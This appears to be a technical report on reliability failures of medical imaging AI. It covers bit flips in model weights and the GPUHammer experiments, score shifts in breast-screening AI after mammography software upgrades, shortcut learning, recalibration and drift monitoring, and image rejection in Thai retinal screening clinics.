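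In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) describe hardware reliability as well studied, with mature test methods, and consider software the greater concern for AI. Their view supports the Bern table's low occurrence score, but they also list the effect of hardware errors on the software among the new challenges.

A brief fault can have a lasting effect if it flips a bit in a weight, one of the numbers the model learned in training. The model then uses the wrong weight for every scan until the software reloads the model, so a random event becomes a systematic failure. A flipped bit in an intermediate result can affect only that scan, because the next scan overwrites it.

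### One changed bit in a weight of 0.5

A common format for weights is 32-bit floating point. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction, and the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Many models use a 16-bit format instead, with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Flipping one bit of the 0.5 gives these results:

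| Bit that flips | Result in 32-bit format | Result in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.5005 |

In the 32-bit format, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only about 6 × 10^−8. The most dangerous bit to flip is the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in every number between −2 and 2. Trained weights mostly fall well inside that range, so flipping this bit would multiply nearly any weight by 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38). Flipping a lower exponent bit can also do harm. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024), a survey of how radiation affects models on board spacecraft, gives an example in which such a flip turns 12.38 into about 53 billion.

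A changed bit can do less damage to a weight in the 16-bit format, because changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by only 65,536. That is still enough for the weight to dominate the others in its layer. The number of dangerous bits stays the same, because each weight still has one. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and therefore its full range.

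Eight-bit integers are safer in this respect because they have no exponent. If they represent weights between −1 and 1 in 256 steps, the worst flip moves a weight by 128 steps, for example from 0.5 to −0.5.

### Why most flips vanish and a few ruin every output

Each layer of an imaging network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sums on. A small error in one weight slightly shifts a few of these sums. The final score may change from 0.8200 to 0.8201, which matters only if the operating threshold lies between the two values. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero and keep only the largest value from each small patch of the image, so an error can disappear before it reaches the final score.

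If a changed bit turns a weight into a huge positive number, the sums that include that weight are enormous for almost any image, and later layers mix them with the other values. Differences between patients' scans then hardly affect the output, and the model may give every scan the same score.

If a number exceeds what the format can hold, the calculation can produce "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined value. Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, testing whether NaN is above a threshold returns false, so software that doesn't check for NaN would report no finding on every scan.

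In experiments, most flips are harmless. The 2024 survey of AI failures describes research on Google's TPU, a processor for machine learning, in which most faults caused by neutrons did not change what the network detected or how it classified an image. *Machine Learning in Space* reports that most single flips had a negligible effect on three U-Nets, a type of network also popular for outlining organs on medical scans. Exponent flips did the most damage in the networks' outer layers.

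Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared random flips with chosen ones in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. When they searched for the most damaging bits, flipping just 13 lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The model had 93 million bits, which works out to eight per weight. The attack probably needed as many as 13 flips because the weights had no exponent, since one flip can be enough in a floating-point model.

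### GPUHammer: flips in a real graphics processor

Much of this research simulates bit flips in software. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced them in real hardware using Rowhammer, an attack in which one program disturbs memory that belongs to another. They tested a small part of the memory of three NVIDIA processors with error correction switched off. Eight bits flipped on the A6000, a workstation model, and none flipped on the A100, a data-centre model, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

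They then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The classifiers sort everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts per model with each flip, moving the model to a random place in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the attempt that did the most damage. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and the other two hit a fraction bit. These are the lower results of each pair:

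| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the highest exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, so a single exponent flip made the models useless. The fraction flips lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points, even in the worst of 50 attempts.

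The worst attempt does not show what a typical flip would do, but flipping the highest exponent bit caused large losses of accuracy within a few attempts. For one of the two flips, Lin and colleagues plotted the worst loss so far against the number of attempts. Averaged over the five models, that loss was 20% of the original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which almost half of all weights were vulnerable to a flip in the highest exponent bit. A random flip in a 16-bit weight hits that bit one time in 16, so perhaps 3% of random flips (1/16 × 1/2) would do serious damage. The attack did little harm to 32-bit models, because none of the available flips lined up with the highest exponent bit. Lin and colleagues think a longer search would probably find some that do.

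*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes security, which concerns attackers, from reliability, which concerns problems that arise without an attacker, such as memory errors and manufacturing variation. GPUHammer is an attack, and the attacker must be able to run a program on the same processor as the model. Some shared cloud services allow this, but on a hospital's own machine the attacker would first have to gain access. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often bits flip in a clinic (O). It is better evidence on severity, because a corrupted weight has the same effect whether an attacker or a cosmic ray flipped the bit.

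Medical models use the same arithmetic. *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?* (2026) tested Mamba, a newer network design, on MedMNIST, a set of benchmarks made from small medical images. The tests included random and targeted bit flips in weights and intermediate results, and the paper concludes that such models need defences. *Hammering the Diagnosis* (2025) examines attacks that use bit flips to plant a Trojan, a hidden misbehaviour, in another type of network that reads medical images. A Trojan would be harder to notice than the collapse in GPUHammer if the model still worked normally on most scans.

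### Loud and silent failures

On the A6000 and similar models, a memory error that the hardware detects but cannot correct ends every running program, and the GPU stays unusable until someone resets it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the Toronto group's follow-up to GPUHammer, cites an average repair time of 0.3 hours for GPU machines in the cloud. Hong and colleagues also count network failures as hardware failures, and a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service cannot use the AI when the connection fails.

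A 20-minute delay could matter for a patient with a suspected stroke, but it is at most an inconvenience for a routine cancer follow-up, particularly if the radiologist can read the scan without the AI. The severity of an outage therefore depends on how much the department relies on the software.

How soon staff would notice a silent fault depends on the direction of the error. If the model suddenly flags every scan, radiologists will probably complain within the hour. If it flags none, the output looks like a run of healthy patients. The invented model from the first section flags 18% of scans at a threshold of 0.3, so even when it is working correctly, 20 scans in a row would go unflagged about one time in 50. In a screening programme where the model flags 5% of scans, 60 in a row would go unflagged by chance about one time in 20.

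Somebody would also have to be counting the marks. The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues showed that radiologists can't be relied on to make up for missing ones.

A moderate error is even harder to notice. If a flipped bit lowered every score by 0.3, the hypothetical model would still flag about 10% of patients, and most of its marks would be correct.

### Safeguards and their limits

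Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data so the hardware can check whether the block has changed. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. All eight flips in GPUHammer were single-bit flips, which ECC can correct. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025). According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre processors, and some of the newest automatically correct errors within the memory chips.

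On processors like the A6000, error-correcting code (ECC) is off by default because it uses memory and slows programs. Lin and colleagues report that ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory, and they measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. A scan that takes a minute to process would take at most six seconds longer, which few clinics would notice.

If three bits flip in one block, ECC can "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues attacked four models of NVIDIA workstation graphics processor with ECC off and counted 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. When they repeated the attack on an A6000 with ECC on, they had to reset the processor about once an hour and found one silent error. ECC thus turned nearly all the uncorrectable errors into crashes, which are much better than silent errors in a clinic.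 The same attack caused no flips on the newer processors and other memory types they tried.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, passed on the guidance to its members to keep ECC on but combine it with other protections, review who shares each GPU, and monitor the error counts. Monitoring also helps with accidental faults, because a rising number of corrected errors may point to a failing part. However, the counter does not register silent errors, and Lin and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections.

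ECC also protects only stored data. A defective multiplication circuit can write a wrong product to memory, and ECC will preserve the error. *Global Clipper* (2024), a paper on networks that detect objects in images, argues that ECC's limits make other techniques necessary.

A checksum is a number computed from all the model's weights, and almost any change to the weights changes it. The software computes the checksum when it loads the model and again at intervals, and reloads the model if the result has changed. It has to check the copy in the GPU's memory, since the file on the disk is probably intact. A checksum can't detect errors in intermediate results, because these differ for every scan, and if a bit in the weights flips just after one check, the error remains until the next.

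Range limits work during the calculation. The developers record the highest and lowest values that each layer produces on normal images, and the software replaces any value beyond them with the nearest limit. An intermediate result of 10^38 might then become 6, so it can no longer overwhelm the other values. The output may still be wrong, and if the software doesn't log the event, the limit hides a fault that would otherwise have been obvious. Limits based on one scanner's images could also distort the results for legitimate scans from another.

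The simplest safeguard for a clinic is a fixed test image, because it requires no access to the vendor's code. Every morning a script runs the same scan through the model and compares the score with the stored one, allowing for small rounding differences. A single image tests only part of the model. Faulty weights that respond to calcifications, for example, may have no effect on a scan without any, so the clinic should use several scans, some with disease and some without. Scans that score near 0 or 1 are less useful, since their scores barely change when a value inside the model changes.

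The daily test will not catch a transient error that affects a single patient's scan. To catch such errors, the clinic could run the model twice on each scan and compare the results, which would double the computing time. A random fault in only one run would make the results differ, but the model's own mistakes would appear in both.

### Scoring loud and silent hardware failures separately

The Bern table has one row for a prediction that fails because of the hardware. Splitting it gives the following scores, which are only an illustration:

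| Hardware failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern table: major delay, almost certain to be noticed | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Outage of some minutes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Silent fault, severity unchanged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Silent fault that leads to a missed tumour | 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

The score of 5 holds only if detection is nearly certain. For a silent fault in a clinic without these safeguards, a D of 10 is more realistic. S should be 8, as for the non-robust model, because the patient's tumour goes untreated either way. The resulting RPN of 80 is well above the 30 for improper inputs but far below the non-robust model's 240. Under Task Group 100's rule, the severity of 8 would make the silent fault high-risk regardless of its RPN.

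The O of 1 is also uncertain, because a corrupted weight affects every scan until someone reloads the model. If a serious flip happens once in ten years, and the clinic reloads the model once a month and has no other check, the weight could be wrong for 30 days out of 3,650, or 0.8% of scans. That would give an O of 7 and an RPN of 560 (7 × 8 × 10). A daily test image that exposed the fault would limit the error to one day, or 0.03% of scans, for an O of 3. The clinic would also know which scans to read again.

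## Non-robust models: breast-screening AI after a change in the mammography system

The non-robust model has the highest RPN in the Bern table, 240. Breast screening provides unusually good evidence about this failure because programmes take the same four X-ray views of nearly every woman, keep the images for years and eventually learn who had cancer. In several programmes, an AI product's scores shifted when the mammography machine or its software changed, even though the AI was the same and the images were valid mammograms that nobody had tampered with.

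A mammography machine's software processes what the detector measures, reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting the contrast to suit a human reader. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that centres rarely keep the unprocessed data for long, so AI companies design their products for the processed images. A new version of the processing software can therefore change the images the AI receives, even if the AI itself has not changed.

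### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers assess the images, a third decides if they disagree, and the service recalls the woman for further tests if the images look suspicious. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial AI product from the London company Kheiron, on 55,916 past screens from 2016 to 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

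Mia gives each screen a score between 0 and 1. At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well. Its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.95, which means a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen woman without it.

Kheiron then received 16,204 of the screens and used them to set a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. At this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. The staggered dates are strong evidence that the software was responsible, since a change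 in the women would probably have affected all the machines at once.

The radiologists did not have the same problem. The first reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9% after the upgrade, and specificity rose from 95.1% to 95.6%. Mackenzie and colleagues, who seem to be describing the same upgrade, report that it changed image sharpness in a way that was hardly visible to the eye.

The remedy was one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. These are the results for the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them:

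| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 | 86.1% | 95.2% |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 women from Mia's recall list, 21 of whom had cancer. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did. However, the 303 cancers are only those that routine screening found. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, after the service has found no cancer.

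### How a shift in the scores changes the results

A simplified model shows how this can happen while the AUC stays high. Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The threshold is 1.645. If a software upgrade adds a constant s to every score, the results are

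false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − s)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2 − s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies this to 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, which is about the proportion in Aberdeen:

| Shift s | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False alarms | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 64% | 496 | 51 | 0.92 |
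| +0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 1,251 | 64 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 159 | 35 | 0.92 |

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the order unchanged. A hospital that checked the AI after an upgrade by calculating the AUC would therefore find nothing wrong. Even if half the machines had the upgrade, mixing shifted and unshifted scores, the AUC would fall only from 0.921 to 0.915.

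Aberdeen had an upward shift, which is expensive but hard to overlook. A downward shift is more dangerous. In the example, the model misses 16 more cancers while false alarms fall by two thirds, which a busy department might well mistake for an improvement.

### The same problem with other machines and products

Kheiron's staff studied the problem further with researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model of their own on 12,285 cases. They set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity, then applied it to images from three other manufacturers' scanners, with about 4,000 cases from each. The AUC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced.

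They summarised the results with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On the IMS Giotto scanner, correcting the scores raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. The correction barely changed the index on the Siemens scanner (0.599 before, 0.594 after) or the GE scanner (0.644 before, 0.640 after), although it did restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index can also hide a shift when sensitivity rises and specificity falls by similar amounts, as had happened on these two scanners.

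Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images from the Hologic scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, which shows that sharpening alone can cause a jump like the one in Aberdeen.

Google's system had similar difficulties in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran at 12 screening sites in the winter of 2023–24 without influencing anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds on images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in their earlier test on stored images.

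In that earlier test, which covered 115,973 women, the AI recalled 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen. Two companies' products therefore recalled too many women on the same type of machine, so the problem in Aberdeen is less likely to have been specific to Mia.

The shift can also go in the dangerous direction. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied iCAD's ProFound AI to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three types of machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues first chose the best single threshold for all machines, 23, and then the best one for each:

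| Machine | Flagged, single threshold | Sensitivity | Own threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the single threshold, the AI failed to flag 16 cancers that the radiologists had found. Twelve of these were on images from the Philips machine, which produced only a quarter of the mammograms. The median score of the cancers that radiologists found was 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. A radiologist who reads images from all three and has learned to worry about scores around 75 could easily dismiss a score of 28 from the Philips machine.

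The product was licensed for all three machines. An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This may explain the result, but differences in image quality or processing could also be responsible. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so although the measured sensitivity was 65.7%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

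Opportunities for such shifts are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software, and several image-processing settings per model. One centre had processing named after it that no other centre used. The radiation dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. One physics department's Hologic machines ran two to six software versions at any one time, according to records going back to 2011.

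The same problem occurs in ultrasound. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) tested breast cancer diagnosis models on images from old and new software. Some models performed well after the update, but others generalised poorly.

### Acquisition, population and prevalence shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In an acquisition shift, the patients are the same but the machine or its settings produce different images, as in Aberdeen. In a population shift, the patients themselves differ. For example, if a screening programme began to invite women in their forties, more of the women screened would have dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, even if each healthy or diseased patient looks the same as before.

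Prevalence changes the probability that a flagged woman has cancer, but not the model's sensitivity or specificity. In the simplified model without a shift, 51 of the 547 women flagged in screening have cancer, about one in 11. If the same model were used with the same threshold in a clinic for women with symptoms, where perhaps one in ten has cancer, more than half of the women it flagged would have cancer.

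In practice, several shifts often happen at once. Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference between their two periods to newer machines, human readers who had become less inclined to recall women, and a different mix of cases. *The silent trial* describes a model for assessing obstructed kidneys in young children. Its performance dropped sharply on new patients, who were younger than the children in the training data (35 weeks on average rather than 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right. Their images also looked different, even after identical preprocessing. Adding age and side to the model's inputs improved its AUC only slightly, so the difference in the images may have contributed more to the drop.

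An acquisition shift may require only a new threshold, whereas a change in the patients may require new training data. Resetting the threshold without knowing which change has occurred can worsen the model's performance.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also rely on signs of where an image came from, because they helped it predict the diagnosis during training. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that such networks could also identify, almost without error, which hospital an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another, so identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right, which looks different between hospitals.

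In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem with networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers had often taken the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. The networks used markers and the patient's position, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Petersen and colleagues list another example, a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of what the X-ray showed.

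Shortcuts do more damage than a shifted threshold because they disrupt the ranking of patients. At a new hospital, the marker no longer predicts the disease, so patients with pneumonia do not reliably score higher than those without it, and no threshold can separate the two groups. This failure does show up in the AUC if someone measures it at the new hospital. On held-out images from the original hospitals, the shortcut would instead improve the model's test results.

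Foundation models are large networks that developers first train on huge numbers of images, mostly without diagnoses, and then adapt to particular tasks. In 2025, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten foundation models for tissue slides and found that, despite their varied training, all ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. Only one encoded the tissue's biology more strongly than the centre, and only slightly. A diagnostic tool built on such a model could therefore use the centre as a shortcut, although these results do not prove that it will.

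### Recalibration with and without diagnoses

In Aberdeen, recalibration meant choosing a new threshold using cases with known outcomes. Kheiron's first set of cases included 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose next screening three years later was also clear. Too few of the cancers dated from after the upgrade, so Kheiron needed 35 more. A centre that finds two cancers a week would need about four months to collect 35 and nearly two years to collect 200, during which the system might be upgraded again.

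Roschewitz and colleagues propose a method, unsupervised prediction alignment, that needs no diagnoses. The software records the model's scores on a reference set from the original scanner and on a sample from the new one. It then maps each new score to the reference score at the same percentile. If 90% of the new scanner's scores are below 0.40, and 90% of the reference scores are below 0.25, a new score of 0.40 becomes 0.25. The threshold does not change. In their tests, 250 cases from the new scanner were enough, and a screening site can collect that many in days. The method treats each scanner separately, so upgrading one machine does not affect the scores from the others.

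The method keeps a scanner's scores in the same order, so it cannot repair a model whose ranking has deteriorated. It also assumes that the disease is about equally common in both sets. Suppose a hospital takes the simplified model from screening, where 0.8% of women have cancer, to a clinic where 10% do, and the scores have not shifted. The model flags 10.9% of the women there, compared with 5.5% in screening. The alignment would lower the scores until only 5.5% of the women were above the threshold, as if the scanner had caused the extra high scores. Sensitivity would drop from 64% to 42%, so the correction would do as much harm as the downward shift in the earlier example.

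Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction if the cause of a shift is unclear and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can investigate. They also point out that regulators would have to agree in advance to a device that adjusts itself.

Kelly and colleagues reset their thresholds by hand after two weeks, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. In the following weeks, one service met this target exactly, with recall rates of 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the first reader. The other was still far off, at 10% and 4.7%. A threshold that seems right for the women screened in one fortnight may not suit those screened in the next, because the mix of cases varies from week to week.

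A lower threshold helped on the Philips machine in Switzerland, but the AI still missed eight of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. Blum and colleagues conclude that it may be better not to use an AI product on some machines. Their device-specific results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

Recalibration can also fail for administrative reasons. In 2023, the Aberdeen service used a newer version of Mia in live screening, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Kheiron recommended recalibrating it beforehand, but there was no time and the approvals were too difficult to get. The team instead used thresholds derived from the earlier data and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study.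 The AI's recall rate was 14.6%, slightly higher than the 13.0% in the earlier work, and it helped the service find 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women. Pausing changes evidently works for a seven-month study, but a hospital can't postpone software upgrades indefinitely.

### Training on images from several manufacturers

A model trained on images from many types of scanner should depend less on any one of them. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, tested this by training three models to recognise dense breasts, an easier task than finding cancer. They trained one on Hologic images, one on GE images and one on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, using images from 2,169 women for each.

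The single-manufacturer models had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97 on images from their own manufacturer. The Hologic model's AUC was 0.90 on Siemens images but only 0.56 on GE images, barely better than chance. The GE model's AUCs on images from the other two manufacturers were only 0.68 and 0.63. Hickman and colleagues also trained five more Hologic models on different women, and their AUCs on Hologic images varied by less than 0.01, so random variation in which women were chosen can't explain such large gaps.

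The mixed model performed best overall, but it did worse on GE images than the model trained only on GE images. GE's detectors have larger pixels than the other two manufacturers' detectors (100 micrometres instead of 70), but Hickman and colleagues could not tell whether the detector or the processing caused the difference.

Unlike the upgrade in Aberdeen, the change of manufacturer here ruined the ranking, so a new threshold would not have helped. Training on varied data is therefore useful, but it cannot cover future software. Mia's training data included images from four manufacturers' systems, yet a routine upgrade still tripled its recall rate. Mackenzie and colleagues add that training data are always a few years old, because developers must wait for the next screening round before they can count a woman as healthy.

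### Why drift monitoring is slow

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's performance after its introduction. The most direct way to detect it is to track sensitivity, but this requires knowing who has cancer. A centre that screens 250 women a week sees about two cancers a week. In the simplified model, establishing a fall in sensitivity from 64% to 44% with reasonable confidence (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power) takes roughly 40 cancers, or about 20 weeks of screening. The biopsy results then take further weeks or months to arrive.

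Cancers that both the AI and the readers miss take even longer to find, because they are found only when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up for their test on stored images. When de Vries and colleagues published their results in March 2026, they still lacked a complete record of interval cancers among the women screened in 2023.

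Kelly and colleagues used the share of women whom the AI flags as a substitute because it is available the same day. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a suitable technique from manufacturing, statistical process control, which sets limits for normal variation and raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside them. With 250 women a week, the simplified model flags about 14, and limits of three standard deviations would be at about 3 and 25. An upward shift of 0.5 raises the number to about 33 and sets off the alarm in the first week. A downward shift is more dangerous but takes longer to detect, because it lowers the number to about 5, still within the limits. Over four weeks, the count would be 19 instead of 55, well below the lower limit of 33.

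A stable flag rate doesn't prove that the model is still safe. A shift in the images and a change in the patients can have opposite effects on the flag rate that cancel out, or the model can get worse at ranking cases while its scores keep the same distribution.

Monitoring the mammography machines reveals a change sooner than monitoring the AI's results. In Aberdeen, the header of every image included the software version, so a script that flagged any unfamiliar version would have caught the upgrade on the first day. Such a script has to be adapted to each manufacturer, because manufacturers store the processing settings in different header fields. On some Hologic machines, a single field contains up to 145 separate items.

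The fixed test image that can expose a corrupted weight cannot detect a change in the mammography system, because it is a stored file that bypasses the machine and produces the same score before and after the upgrade. A phantom, an object with breast-like structures that physicists X-ray to test image quality, does go through the machine. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms to monitor AI, though Mackenzie and colleagues warn that the image processing may treat a test object differently from real tissue.

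Monitoring also depends on people continuing to read the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that if no radiologist reads the X-rays that an AI classifies as normal, the usual comparison between readers is lost. It suggests having radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays. Stogiannos and colleagues note that vendors do not always carry out the post-sale surveillance that regulations require.

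### Scoring false alarms and missed cancers separately

The Bern table's O of 3 means one failure in 2,000 scans and is based on the assumption that the images resemble those the model was trained on. That assumption failed in Aberdeen after the mammography system was upgraded. The lowest monthly recall rate after the upgrade was more than ten percentage points above the highest before it. O is 10 when failures exceed 5%, so with the Bern values for S and D, the RPN becomes 800 (10 × 8 × 10).

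That figure is too high, because it combines the frequency of false alarms with the severity of missed tumours. A needless recall causes worry and further tests, and a score of 3 seems fair for most women. Using the simplified model for the frequencies and keeping D at 10, the illustration looks like this:

| Failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern table: non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
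| Aberdeen upgrade, with every error scored as a missed tumour | 10 | 8 | 10 | 800 |
| Upward shift: additional false alarms (7.6% of women) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| Downward shift: additional missed cancers (0.16%) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Downward shift every two years, corrected after four weeks | 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

A D of 10 is pessimistic for false alarms, since radiologists are fairly good at dismissing them, but it is more realistic for missed cancers. The Swiss data suggest that an O of 5 for missed cancers is not too high. With the single threshold, the AI left 12 cancers unflagged among 5,764 mammograms from the Philips machine (0.21%), a rate that would give an O of 6.

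In the last row, the shift affects four weeks out of 104, so additional missed cancers occur in about 0.006% of all women screened. Monitoring lowers O rather than D because it shortens the period in which the model is wrong but does not help anyone recognise an error on an individual mammogram.

These rows count only the errors that a shift adds. Without any shift, the simplified model already misses 29 of 80 cancers, which is 0.29% of the women screened and would mean an O of 6 and an RPN of 480. The Bern table has no row for errors on ordinary images unless every such error counts as a lack of robustness, in which case an O of 3 was too low from the start.

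## Improper inputs: retinal photographs in Thai clinics

The Bern table gives improper inputs an RPN of 30 because Mercolli and colleagues expect them to be rare and think the resulting output would look wrong. That may be reasonable for PET/CT, where trained staff operate a few expensive scanners. In screening for diabetic eye disease, nurses photograph many patients a day with much simpler cameras. When Google tested an AI system in 11 Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

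### A strict quality check in busy clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early detection and treatment greatly reduce the risk. A nurse photographs the retina through the pupil, and a trained reader checks the photograph for leaking or blocked vessels.

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics had retinal photographs assessed before the AI arrived. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got answers one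 to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious photographs by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and set it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blurs and dark areas that could hide important parts of the retina.

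Pupil size also matters, because the camera's flash has to pass through the pupil. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports results from 700 patients photographed with a hand-held camera before and after pupil-widening drops. One of the two graders could not read at least one eye in 31.0% of patients before the drops and 11.4% afterwards. But the drops take time to work and blur vision for hours, so many clinics first try without them.

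Slow internet connections caused further delays, since the system had to upload each photograph to the cloud. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

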